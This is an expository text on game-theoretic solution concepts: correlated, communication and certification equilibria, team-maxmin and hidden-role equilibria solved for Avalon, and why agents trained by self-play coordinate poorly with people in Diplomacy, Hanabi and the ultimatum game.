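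These results describe the whole record of play and give little information about the next round. In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose the players take turns switching to the best response to each other's last move. They cycle through the six non-tied outcomes in a fixed order, so their record converges to the correlated equilibrium worth 0, but their behaviour never settles. If each player instead played their average strategy independently, they would mix evenly and earn −2. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that play can stay chaotic even when swap regret shrinks at the best possible rate.

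A coarse correlated equilibrium can also consist entirely of *strictly dominated* actions, meaning actions for which some alternative earns more whatever the other players do. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example that amounts to the button game with a second pair of buttons that work the same way but charge a fee, say 0.4. Each paid button is strictly dominated by its free version, which earns 0.4 more. Suppose both players press paid left in half the rounds and paid right in the other half, always matching. Each earns 0.6 per round. Always pressing the same free button would match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, so neither player has any regret. A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because a player told to press paid left would do better by pressing free left.

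Whether no-regret learners end up playing dominated actions depends on the algorithm. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in two-player games a large class of learners, including regret matching, stops using strictly dominated actions. These learners play only actions with positive regret, and once regret is small, all such actions are nearly best responses to the opponent's average play. However, Piliouras and colleagues construct other no-regret algorithms that converge to outcomes made up entirely of dominated actions.

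An opponent can also exploit a no-regret learner. In this game from Hartline's review, each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader commits to a fixed mixture and the learner best-responds, the leader can't average more than 0. The leader can earn more by playing up for 500 rounds and then down for 500 against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far. The learner plays left for 550 rounds, until left has lost its lead, and then plays right. Middle would now be better, but its total is still negative from the first half and reaches zero only in the last round. The leader earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The learner ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more.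 A learner that tracked swap regret would have noticed that middle beat right in every round in which it played right. Hartline proves that no leader can sustain this kind of advantage against a learner whose swap regret vanishes.

### Advice in a game tree

In a game with several moves, the mediator also has to choose when to speak. Suppose Ann has a project that is good or bad with equal probability, and only she knows which. She writes "red" or "blue" on an application to Bob, who funds the project or refuses. Ann earns 1 if he funds it. Bob earns 2 by funding a good project, loses 3 by funding a bad one and gets 0 by refusing. Without a mediator, Bob always refuses. The colour itself doesn't affect the payoffs, so if one colour got more funding, Ann would write it whatever her project was like. Good and bad projects would then be equally likely to get funding, and Bob would lose ½ on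 the average project he funded.

In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator gives each player a complete plan before the game starts. That doesn't help here, because Ann's plan includes the colours for both a good and a bad project, and she can use whichever colour works better regardless of the project's quality.

Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, proposed that the mediator should still draw the plans in advance but reveal each move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys gets no more advice. In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* of this kind, the mediator can pick a colour at random as a password and advise Bob to fund only applications in that colour. It recommends the password to Ann if her project is good, and a colour chosen by a separate coin toss if it is bad. With a bad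 project, Ann has an even chance with either colour, so she has no reason to disobey. When Bob sees the password, the project is good with probability 2/3, and funding it earns him $2\cdot\tfrac23-3\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac13$ on average. With ten colours instead of two, only one bad project in ten would be funded.

There are two coarse versions. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) studies the *extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which players decide at each information set whether to follow the next recommendation before they see it. In the *normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium*, they decide once, before the game starts, whether to let the mediator play for them. If Ann had to decide that early, the mediator could give her the wrong colour for every bad project, and Bob would fund only good ones. Ann would get funding half the time, no less often than if she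 always picked her own colour. The less players know when they decide, the fewer chances they have to gain by disobeying, so the coarse versions allow more outcomes.

### Reporting to the mediator

In a *communication equilibrium*, which Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, players send messages to the mediator as well as receiving its advice. Each player sends a message before each move, and it may be false or empty. The mediator bases its recommendation on all the messages it has received so far from all the players, so it can pass information from one player to another. Suppose Ann can't speak to Bob directly in the button game where only she sees which button pays and only he can press one. Plans drawn in advance can't tell Bob which button to press, so the players earn ½ on average. With a mediator who passes Ann's report on to Bob, they earn 1.

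In the funding game, Ann and Bob want different things, so she may lie. If her project is bad, she can report that it is good and receive the same advice as if it were, so Bob goes back to refusing everyone.

A *certification equilibrium* limits these lies by making some reports provable. Each information set has its own list of messages that a player there can send. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) extended the concept to game trees and defined an extreme case, the *full-certification equilibrium*, in which players can stay silent but cannot lie. If Ann can prove that her project is good, the mediator can advise Bob to fund exactly the good ones. The table gives the players' average payoffs in the funding game in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

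| Solution concept | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated | 0 | 0 |
| Extensive-form correlated | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Normal-form coarse correlated | 0.5 | 1 |
| Communication | 0 | 0 |
| Full-certification | 0.5 | 1 |

Players could exchange all kinds of messages with a mediator, so searching for the best arrangement would be hard without the *revelation principle*. It states that anything players can achieve with some system of messages, they can also achieve with a *direct* one, in which they report their true information and the mediator tells them what to do. This works because the mediator can take any equilibrium and work out the messages on the players' behalf. When Ann reports the truth, the mediator determines which message she would have sent and which reply she would have received, then recommends the action she would have taken. If she could gain by lying to this mediator,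 she could have gained in the original arrangement by behaving as if the lie were true, so that arrangement would not have been an equilibrium.

When some reports are provable, the last step can fail. Suppose a player at information set A can claim to be at B, and a player at B can claim to be at C, but a player at A cannot claim to be at C. By claiming to be at B, a player at A would get the mediator to act as if she had claimed to be at C. The *nested range condition* rules this out by requiring that any player who can claim to be at B can also send every message available at B. Full certification always satisfies this condition.

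### Why the mediator's memory matters

An algorithm can find one extensive-form correlated equilibrium of a game in polynomial time, but finding the best one, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard in general. Von Stengel and Forges found an efficient method for two-player games without chance moves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) extends it to two-player games in which both players see every chance move, such as a public roll of the dice. Private cards or a third player can make the problem intractable again.

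Zhang and Sandholm proved that the best communication equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, even though the mediator also has to deal with reports and lies. The same is true of certification equilibria that meet the nested range condition. They explain the difference from extensive-form correlated equilibria by treating the mediator as a player. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator's advice to Bob may depend only on its dealings with Bob, although it must fit together with the advice to Ann. The mediator has to act as if it had forgotten its dealings with Ann, so it lacks perfect recall. The strategies of a player with perfect recall can be described by a short set of linear equations, which divide the probability of reaching each information set among the actions there, so optimising over them is a linear programming problem. In general, no such short description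 is available for players without perfect recall.

Their proof adds the mediator to the game. At each move, the player reports an information set or stays silent, the mediator recommends an action, and the player acts. By the revelation principle, the algorithm can fix every player's strategy as "report truthfully and obey". It then has to choose only the mediator's strategy, which must maximise the objective while leaving no player a profitable way to lie or disobey. Both the objective and these constraints can be written in linear form.

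A game that recorded every possible conversation would be far too large, so Zhang and Sandholm shrink it in two ways. Equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone, so they leave out every case in which two players have deviated. They also replace with silence any report that the mediator could immediately recognise as false. The new game's size is then at most proportional to the number of histories in the original game times the number of *sequences* (pairs of an information set and an action) in it. With full certification there are no lies to track, and the new game is only slightly larger than the original.

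Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow in practice. The table shows total payoffs and computing times for two of Zhang and Sandholm's test games. The first column comes from earlier work, so its times are only roughly comparable to the others.

| Game | Extensive-form correlated | Full-certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling and bribery (5,632 endings) | 15.00 in 2.5 seconds | 15.00 in 1.8 seconds | 0.82 in 17 minutes |
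| Ridesharing (4,096 endings) | 10.79 in 6.6 minutes | 11.49 in 0.2 seconds | 11.46 in 7.7 minutes |

In the smuggling game, as in the funding game, a mediator that has to believe what it hears is of little use. In the ridesharing game, drivers gain when the mediator passes on what others have seen, even though the drivers could lie to it. Zhang and Sandholm argue that many applications usually given for correlated equilibrium should use communication or certification equilibrium instead, because a real mediator would remember what people told it. This is persuasive for a ridesharing company. But the table also shows that the results depend heavily on whether people can prove what they say, which the designer may not be able to choose.

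Learners can reach several of these concepts without a mediator if they minimise the right kind of regret. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2024), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, classify the kinds of regret by what a player considering disobeying may ask an imaginary mediator. If she may ask nothing, the result is a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium. If she learns the recommendation for each information set as she reaches it, the result is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. If she can see her whole plan in advance, the result is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, for which they knew of no efficient learning algorithm. The strictest concept for which they did know of one was the *linear correlated equilibrium*. It lets her ask any number of questions at any time, even about information sets she is not at, but each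 answer limits what she can ask next.

### Mediators for people

These concepts fit best where a mediator already exists. Zhang and Sandholm mention online marketplaces and ridesharing companies, and Farina and Sandholm mention traffic control. But people do not follow every mediator. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) had people play Chicken with private recommendations. The participants followed the recommendations only if these came from a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the Nash equilibria. They did not reliably follow recommendations from a worse correlated equilibrium, even though it also satisfied the obedience constraints. Nor did they follow recommendations that offered high payoffs but gave them a reason to disobey. The obedience constraints therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for people to cooperate with a mediator.

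Poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy have no mediator, but players who can talk may sometimes do without one. Two people can toss a fair coin by saying "heads" or "tails" at the same moment and checking whether their words match, which neither can bias. In Chicken, this lets them choose fairly between the two lopsided equilibria, for an average of 4.5 each. The 5.25 equilibrium needs recommendations that each player keeps private, which two people can't produce by ordinary conversation without cryptography. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can produce them by talking in private pairs.

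Players with a mediator still have to select an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so there are at least as many to choose from. In Chicken, a mediator who maximises the total payoff gives each player 5.25 on average, but Ann would prefer one who always tells her to go straight and Bob to swerve, and both mediators satisfy the obedience constraints. Someone has to choose the mediator's objective, which raises the same disagreements about fairness as bargaining does.

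Players who agree on the equilibrium still need the same mediator. Suppose Ann and Bob have navigation apps from different companies, and both apps use the 5.25 equilibrium but make independent random draws. Each app recommends swerving three-quarters of the time, but Ann's recommendation gives her no information about Bob's. When her app recommends swerving, doing so earns her 5 on average, while going straight earns 5.25. She should therefore go straight, and if Bob reasons the same way, they crash.

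## Teams and hidden roles

Independent random draws also hurt players who want the same thing. Suppose Ann and Bob form a team against Carol, and all three name heads or tails at once. The team gets 1 if Ann and Bob match each other and differ from Carol, and 0 otherwise. Carol wants the team to get 0.

If all three name heads, the team gets 0, yet this is a Nash equilibrium. If only Ann or only Bob switches to tails, the two no longer match, and Carol has no reason to switch. Ann and Bob would win if they both switched, but Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone.

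They do better if each tosses a coin. Whatever Carol names, they then both name the other side, and so win, with probability 1/4. No other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. If Ann names heads with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, they win with probability $pq$ when Carol names tails and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when she names heads. The product of these is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so they can't both be above 1/4.

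If Ann and Bob toss a single coin beforehand and both name the result, they always match. Carol hasn't seen the coin, so she differs from them half the time, and the team wins 1/2 on average.

### Three versions of team-maxmin equilibrium

In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller proposed *team-maxmin equilibrium* for a team whose members share a payoff $u$ and face a single adversary. The teammates choose the independent strategies that earn the most against an adversary who knows those strategies and best-responds:

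$$\max_{\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_t}\;\min_{\sigma_A}\;u(\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_t,\sigma_A).$$

In the coin game this is worth 1/4. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that all team-maxmin equilibria of a game have the same value and that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) added two versions for teammates who can communicate. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation*, they can agree on a joint plan before the game, including shared random draws. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium with communication*, they can also exchange information during play. The two are equivalent if everyone moves once, at the same time. To show how they can differ, Celli and Gatti add a "spy", a teammate who sees the adversary's move but has no move of their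 own. In the coin game, suppose Carol writes down her choice first and Dan, a third teammate, reads it. An advance agreement is still worth only 1/2, but if Dan can tell the others what he saw, they win every time.

| Solution concept | Coin game | Coin game with Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Worst Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Team-maxmin | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Team-maxmin with correlation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Team-maxmin with communication | 1/2 | 1 |

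The loss from acting independently can be much larger. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the team wins only if every player, including the adversary, picks the same option. With four teammates and ten options, the team wins one time in ten if the teammates share a random draw, but only one time in 10,000 if each draws independently. But in games with two teammates, random payoffs and many actions per player, Basilico and colleagues found that correlation raised the team's payoff by only about 15% on average. Games with random payoffs rarely require exact matching, so this average is a poor guide to games built around coordination. In one family of pricing games, the advantage of correlation seemed to grow with the number of actions.

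An advance agreement can also hide information from an adversary who hears everything said during play. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Ann and Bob play as a team against Carol. Only Ann sees a coin, and she says "heads" or "tails" aloud. Bob and Carol then both guess the coin, and the team wins if Bob is right and Carol is wrong. Without an agreement, Carol learns as much from Ann's word as Bob does, and the team can't guarantee a win probability above 1/4. But Ann and Bob can secretly toss another coin beforehand to decide whether Ann will tell the truth or say the opposite. Bob is then always right and Carol is right half the time, so the team wins with probability 1/2.

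Correlation also restores the minimax theorem, because a team with a shared coin acts as a single player and gets 1/2 whoever goes first. Without correlation, Ann and Bob can guarantee only 1/4 if they reveal their strategies first. If Carol reveals hers first, her best strategy is to toss a coin, and Ann and Bob can win half the time by both naming heads. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes this *duality gap* as a general feature of team games.

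### What the equilibria cost to compute

The version with the most communication is the easiest to solve. Teammates who tell each other everything are equivalent to one player with perfect recall, so linear programming finds their best strategy in polynomial time. The program needs no constraints to keep teammates honest or obedient, since they all want the same thing.

When teammates can correlate their strategies before play but can't talk during it, the problem is NP-hard in game trees. A coordinator planning for both Ann and Bob would have to forget Ann's card when choosing Bob's move, like the mediator in an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Celli and Gatti solved random three-player games with more than 16,000 endings within an hour when teammates could talk during play, but the limit was a little over 2,000 endings when teammates could only agree beforehand.

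Without correlation, the problem is hard even if each player moves only once, and the exact probabilities may be irrational. If matching on tails is worth 2 in the coin game instead of 1, Ann and Bob should each name heads with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59, which guarantees them $6-4\sqrt2$, about 0.34. An approximate Nash equilibrium of a team game is much easier to find, but it may be the equilibrium worth 0.

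Carminati and colleagues make the version with correlation easier by replacing the forgetful coordinator with one who has perfect recall. Suppose Ann and Bob are colluding at poker, with a coordinator who watches the table but can't see any cards. When Ann has to act, the coordinator gives an instruction for every card she might hold, such as "bet an ace or a king, fold a queen". If she bets, the coordinator rules out the queen. Because the coordinator never sees a card, it never has to forget one, and CFR works again. Ann and Bob can do this without a real coordinator by drawing its complete plan at random before the game and following it in their heads.

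The resulting game can be exponentially larger than the original. But its future depends only on which situations are still possible, so a solver can merge positions where these are the same, however play got there. The result is a *team belief DAG*, a tree whose branches can rejoin. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) introduced an earlier form of it as an alternative to methods that built up the team's strategy one joint plan at a time. In the 2026 version, the work per round of CFR is at most proportional to

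$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of histories, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any decision and $k$ measures how much teammates know that the others don't. If all teammates have the same information, $k=1$. For a game ten moves deep with two actions at each move and $k=2$, merging reduces the bound from about $10^{15}$ to about 55,000, ignoring constant factors.

This is a large improvement for teams with little private information. But $k$ grows with the number of hands the teammates might hold. In Texas hold'em each teammate could hold any of 1,326 hands, so computing exact solutions for colluders in full-size poker is still far from feasible.

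### When players don't know their teammates

Team-maxmin equilibrium assumes that everyone knows who is on which team, but in *hidden-role games* most players don't. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players are secretly mafiosi and know each other's roles. Each night they eliminate a villager, and each day all the players vote to eliminate a suspect. Similar problems arise in computer networks where an attacker controls some machines.

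*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general solution concept for these games. The uninformed majority are called the good players, and the informed minority are called the spies. The construction has three steps.

First, it defines a *communication extension* of the game, which inserts rounds of messages between any two moves of the original game. The messages are either all public or a mixture of public and private. Everyone can see who sent each message and, if it is private, who it was sent to, but only the recipient can read a private message. The good players may choose the number of rounds and the size of the vocabulary.

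Second, it splits every player into two personalities, one good and one spy. The personality that matches Ann's role makes her moves, and the other players see only that Ann acted. Each personality's team is fixed, so the result is an ordinary team game. In the *coordinated* version, one adversary controls all the spy personalities.

Third, a *hidden-role equilibrium* is a team-maxmin equilibrium of this split game. The good personalities choose the strategies that do best against spies who know those strategies and best-respond.

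The good players have to commit to a strategy first. If the spies committed first, the good players could then adopt a long random password and announce it in the opening round. The spies would have fixed their strategies without knowing the password, so anyone who failed to say it would be a spy. When the good players commit first, the spies know the password too and can repeat it. Carminati and colleagues prove that with private channels, having the spies commit first gives the good players as much as they would get if all roles were public.

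The equilibrium rules out correlation in advance for a similar reason. Good personalities who shared the result of a secret coin flip could use it as a password, but real players can't agree on secrets with their teammates before the roles are dealt. Even a small amount of shared randomness can ruin a hidden-role game. Suppose two good players and a spy vote to elect one of themselves, and the winner's team wins. The spy can act like a good player, so the good team wins at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose one good card reads "good A" and the other "good B". Everyone announces their card, and the good players elect someone who is alone in announcing one of these two labels. If the spy copies one label, only the good player with the other label qualifies. If the spy announces neither, only the two good players qualify, so the good team wins in every case.

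### Replacing a mediator with cryptography

Carminati and colleagues show that an algorithm can solve hidden-role games in polynomial time when the players have private channels, one adversary controls all the spies, fewer than half of the players are spies, and the number of players is fixed.

The proof begins by adding a mediator that is always on the good side. By a form of the revelation principle, good players can report what they know and follow its advice. The mediator has to advise everyone, because it doesn't know who the spies are. Spies can lie, but they give themselves away if they send a report that no good player could have sent. This leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary, with at most $|H|^{s+1}$ positions for $s$ spies. Linear programming or CFR can solve it.

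A five-player game shows why the mediator has to randomize. One player is secretly the adversary, everyone picks 0 or 1, and the good team wins only if all five match. The mediator can't tell everyone to pick 0, because the adversary would pick 1. Instead it picks at random, with equal probability, from the 12 sequences in which at most one player's number differs from the rest, and tells each player only their own number. If the adversary is told 0, six sequences are equally likely. In four of them, another player's number differs from the rest, so the team has already lost. In the other two, the remaining players all have 0 or all have 1, and the adversary can't tell which, so it can spoil only one of these cases. The good team therefore wins one time in six. With only public communication, or none, it would win one time in 16.

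Real hidden-role games have no trusted mediator, so the players have to simulate one. *Secure multi-party computation* lets a group calculate something from private inputs without revealing them. It relies on *secret sharing*. Someone can split the number 7 among three players by picking a random line with height 7 at zero, such as $7+3x$, and giving the players its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two players can reconstruct the line and recover the 7, but one player's point is compatible with any height at zero. Real protocols use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Players can also calculate with shares. If each player adds their shares of two secrets, the results are shares of the sum.

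The players store the imaginary mediator's memory as shares. On every turn they enter their reports into the joint calculation, which gives each of them a private recommendation and a new share of the updated memory without revealing the memory itself to anyone. Cryptographers proved in 1989 that such calculations can work as long as more than half the players follow the protocol. The small chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the messages get longer.

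Each condition matters. If spies make up half the players or more, they can break the protocol, and how hard it is to find an equilibrium is an open question. If all talk is public, finding one is NP-hard. It is also hard if nobody coordinates the spies, partly because good players can send different private messages to different spies, who then face a coordination problem even if they began with the same information.

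### Exact solutions for Avalon

Avalon has two spies when five or six people play. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a group for a mission and everyone votes on it. Any spy on the mission can make it fail, and the good players need three successes. Some versions include Merlin, a good player who knows who the spies are. In those versions, the spies can still win after three successes by guessing who Merlin is. Other optional roles are Mordred, a spy whom Merlin can't see, and Percival, a good player who sees both Merlin and the spy Morgana but can't tell which is which.

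The five-player game has at least $10^{56}$ information sets. Carminati and colleagues reduced the game tree to at most about $10^8$ nodes without changing its value, for example by letting the mediator choose every mission. They also proved that in these versions the spies would gain nothing from being controlled by one adversary, so the theorem applies. The table gives the good team's probability of winning.

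| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

Some of these figures are easy to check. With five players, the game reduces to three missions of three people each, and the good team has to win one. Without special roles, the mediator has three guesses at which of the ten possible trios is the good one, so the good team wins 3/10 of the time. If Merlin is present, he secretly tells the mediator the good trio. Both spies may claim to be Merlin too, but the mediator then has at most three trios to try, one for each mission. The good team therefore always wins a mission, and the spies have to pick Merlin from three good players with no clues, so the good team wins the game 2/3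 of the time. Paul Christiano worked out the values in the first two rows by hand in 2018, and the computed values match his.

The game with two Mordreds is stranger. Merlin sees neither spy, so he seems useless. If the good team ignored him, it would win 3/10 of the missions games and then survive a blind guess 2/3 of the time, for a total of 20%. The true value is 5/18, or 27.8%, because Merlin's card tells the mediator that one particular player is good. Suppose Merlin is player A, and nobody else claims the role. The mediator sends ABC, ABD and ABE. Only six trios contain A, so it finds the right one half the time. But putting Merlin on every mission gives the spies information. If the first mission succeeds, they guess him one time in three. If a later one does, they know he is A or B and guess right half the time. The total is

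$$\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{5}{18}.$$

This was the simplest of the new solutions. The others mix many actions, and Carminati and colleagues expect people to find most of them inscrutable.

### A program at a table of people

These win rates assume private channels, while people usually play Avalon by talking aloud. Good players can always ignore a private channel, so with public talk alone they could guarantee no more than these rates. Programs could get around the restriction with *public-key cryptography*, which lets two parties set up a secret code in front of everyone, provided the spies lack the computing power to break it. Carminati and colleagues observe that optimal communication in hidden-role games is therefore likely to look nothing like natural language. The good players would exchange long strings of numbers instead of accusing and defending one another.

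People can't do cryptography in their heads. An equilibrium for public talk without cryptography might suit them better, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can compute one in finite time.

Suppose a program joins four people in five-player Avalon and is assigned a good role. The protocol needs three players to follow it, but the program's two human teammates don't know it exists. They wouldn't understand the program's messages, so the mediator couldn't be simulated. The messages wouldn't prove that the program is good, either, since a spy that knew the protocol could send the same kind of numbers. To help its teammates, the program has to interpret their accusations and votes, and talk in a way they find believable. The hidden-role equilibrium doesn't specify how to do either.

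People also follow conventions that the equilibrium leaves out. In a typical Avalon deck, the ordinary good cards have different pictures, so players could use them like the "good A" and "good B" cards. Carminati and colleagues report a strong convention against this at all levels of play, and they solved the game as if the cards were identical. A program trained by self-play with the real cards might learn to announce its picture, and its human teammates would probably ignore the signal or object to it.

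## Why agents trained on each other fail with people

The Avalon program would be a poor teammate even if it played its part of an equilibrium perfectly. Agents trained by self-play have similar trouble in games without hidden roles, for two separate reasons. An agent may have learned a different equilibrium from the one people use, in which case its designers need to find out which one people follow. Or people may not be playing any equilibrium of the game's stated payoffs, and then the agent needs a model of what they actually do.

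### Four plans for one attack

In No Press Diplomacy, suppose England and Germany are allied against France. England has a fleet in the North Sea, Germany has an army in the Ruhr, and France holds Belgium and Holland with one unit each. Both allied units border both provinces. Neither can dislodge a French unit alone, so one ally must attack while the other supports it. They must settle who attacks and where without talking. The table shows which pairs of orders succeed, counting a success as 1 for each ally.

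| England's order | Germany attacks Belgium | Germany supports into Belgium | Germany attacks Holland | Germany supports into Holland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Belgium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Support into Belgium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack Holland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Support into Holland | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If both attack the same province, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. As in the button game, each of the successful pairs is an equilibrium, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over another. If self-play is equally likely to settle on any of them, an English agent from one run and a German agent from another will match one time in four. Both score 1 in self-play and ¼ on average in cross-play. (In the real game the attacker keeps the province, so each ally would rather attack than support. All four plans are still equilibria, but the allies now disagree about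 which is best.)

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* explains how an agent that plays optimally in one population can do very badly in another. Suppose 70% of German players support an English attack on Belgium, and the other 30% attack Belgium themselves and expect English support. An English agent that attacks Belgium succeeds 70% of the time. One that learned to attack Holland, as part of an equilibrium with different German moves, never succeeds because no German player in this population makes those moves.

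### DORA in the seven-player game

DORA also has a version for the seven-player game, again trained without any human games. In its tests, one copy of an agent played with six copies of another, so an equal share is 14.3%.

The other agents in the test all drew on human games. DipNet imitates human moves. SearchBot starts from a similar imitation and looks for an approximate equilibrium one turn ahead. A third agent, called "human-started" here, began with networks trained on human games and improved them through self-play like DORA's. Throughout its training, which the team stopped early, a frozen imitation network proposed the candidate orders.

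| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored 11.0% among six SearchBots, and SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. A difference in strength can't easily explain both results, because the stronger agent should score above the 14.3% average when it is the outsider, and the weaker agent below it. SearchBot and DipNet fit this expectation, with SearchBot scoring 49.4% among six DipNets and DipNet scoring 0.8% among six SearchBots. DORA and SearchBot both scored below average as outsiders, though DORA's shortfall is only about twice its standard error. The shortfall on both sides is much clearer for DORA and the human-started agent, which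 scored 2.2% and 3.2% among copies of each other.

A second DORA used the same training method with a different random seed. One DORA scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse match. Two runs of the same algorithm should be about equally strong, so most of the shortfall from an equal one-seventh share probably comes from incompatible habits.

We would expect this result if the runs had converged to different equilibria, which is the team's interpretation. But the experiment doesn't establish that they are equilibria. Regret matching has no convergence guarantee with seven players, and even the two-player DORA lost about 90% of its games to an agent trained to exploit it. A simpler possibility is that an outsider steers the game into positions that neither it nor the other agents saw often in training, and that their networks may therefore evaluate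 poorly.

Nor does the experiment show how DORA plays with people, since all its partners were programs. SearchBot learned from human games, but its search can lead it away from human habits. (People did later play the seven-player DORA, and it did worse than agents trained to stay close to human play.)

### Offers that people refuse

Even an agent that knew every human convention could misjudge people who don't maximise the payoffs set by the rules. In the *ultimatum game*, Ann proposes how to divide $10 with Bob, in whole dollars. Each gets the proposed amount if Bob accepts, and both get nothing if he rejects the offer.

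Once Ann has offered $1, Bob has to choose between $1 and nothing, so he should accept. The same reasoning applies to every larger offer. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann therefore offers $1 and keeps $9. (There is another in which she offers nothing and Bob, who has nothing to lose, accepts.)

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a set of meta-analyses, found that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

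Larger stakes make only a modest difference. Raising the amount from a tiny fraction of a country's yearly income per person to 17.6% of it lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Responders rejected less often when the stakes were higher, but the total had to grow by 48% to have the same effect as offering them one more percentage point of it. Practice doesn't remove the pattern either. Experienced proposers offered somewhat less, and experience had no clear effect on rejections.

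Average offers varied a lot between groups. One group in Peru offered 26% on average and one in Japan offered 51%, although these groups had only 21 and 11 participants. Oosterbeek and colleagues had no information on how much offers varied within each experiment.

Nash equilibrium allows much more than subgame perfection does. Suppose Bob plans to reject anything below $4. Ann's best response is to offer $4, and Bob loses nothing by his plan because he never has to carry it out. So an offer of 40% is compatible with a Nash equilibrium. But when the payoffs are just money, the only offer Bob can actually reject in a Nash equilibrium is an offer of nothing. If he rejected a positive offer that Ann makes with any probability, he could gain by accepting it instead.

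A program that plays the subgame perfect equilibrium would offer $1, keeping $9 if the responder accepts. If more than half of responders reject, it earns less than $4.50 on average. Offering $4 would earn at least $4.50 on average if three-quarters of responders accepted, and in the pooled data they accepted 84% of all offers, including the low ones. The same program does well as a responder in a single round, because accepting every positive offer earns the most money whatever the proposer does.

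*Social preferences across different populations* points out that proposers may make large offers because they fear rejection rather than because they want to be fair. If so, a selfish person who expects human responders to refuse low offers may earn more than the equilibrium program.

### Playing Hanabi with people

Hanabi players all receive the same score, so they don't compete over how to divide it. Failures to cooperate are more likely to come from mismatched conventions, which can arise even when no people are playing. When Bard and colleagues paired learning agents from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero. Agents trained by self-play have also done poorly with people in the cooking game Overcooked.

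*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collects the published two-player scores of several agents, out of a maximum of 25. They include SAD, which was trained by self-play, and Other-Play, which uses a training method designed to stop agents from adopting arbitrary private conventions.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other programs | With people |
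|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from experiments with different partners and decks, so small differences mean little. But the agent in the middle row lost only about three points when paired with unfamiliar programs and almost 15 when paired with people, which shows that cross-play between programs can be a misleading test. Agents trained by the same algorithm can share habits that people lack, even across separate runs.

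In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each program. Participants didn't know which program they were playing with, so that its reputation wouldn't influence their ratings. The order of the programs varied between participants.

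The scores with the two programs did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). With only 29 participants, this doesn't show that the programs were equally good partners. Scores rose from the first three games to the last three, which suggests that people were adapting as they played.

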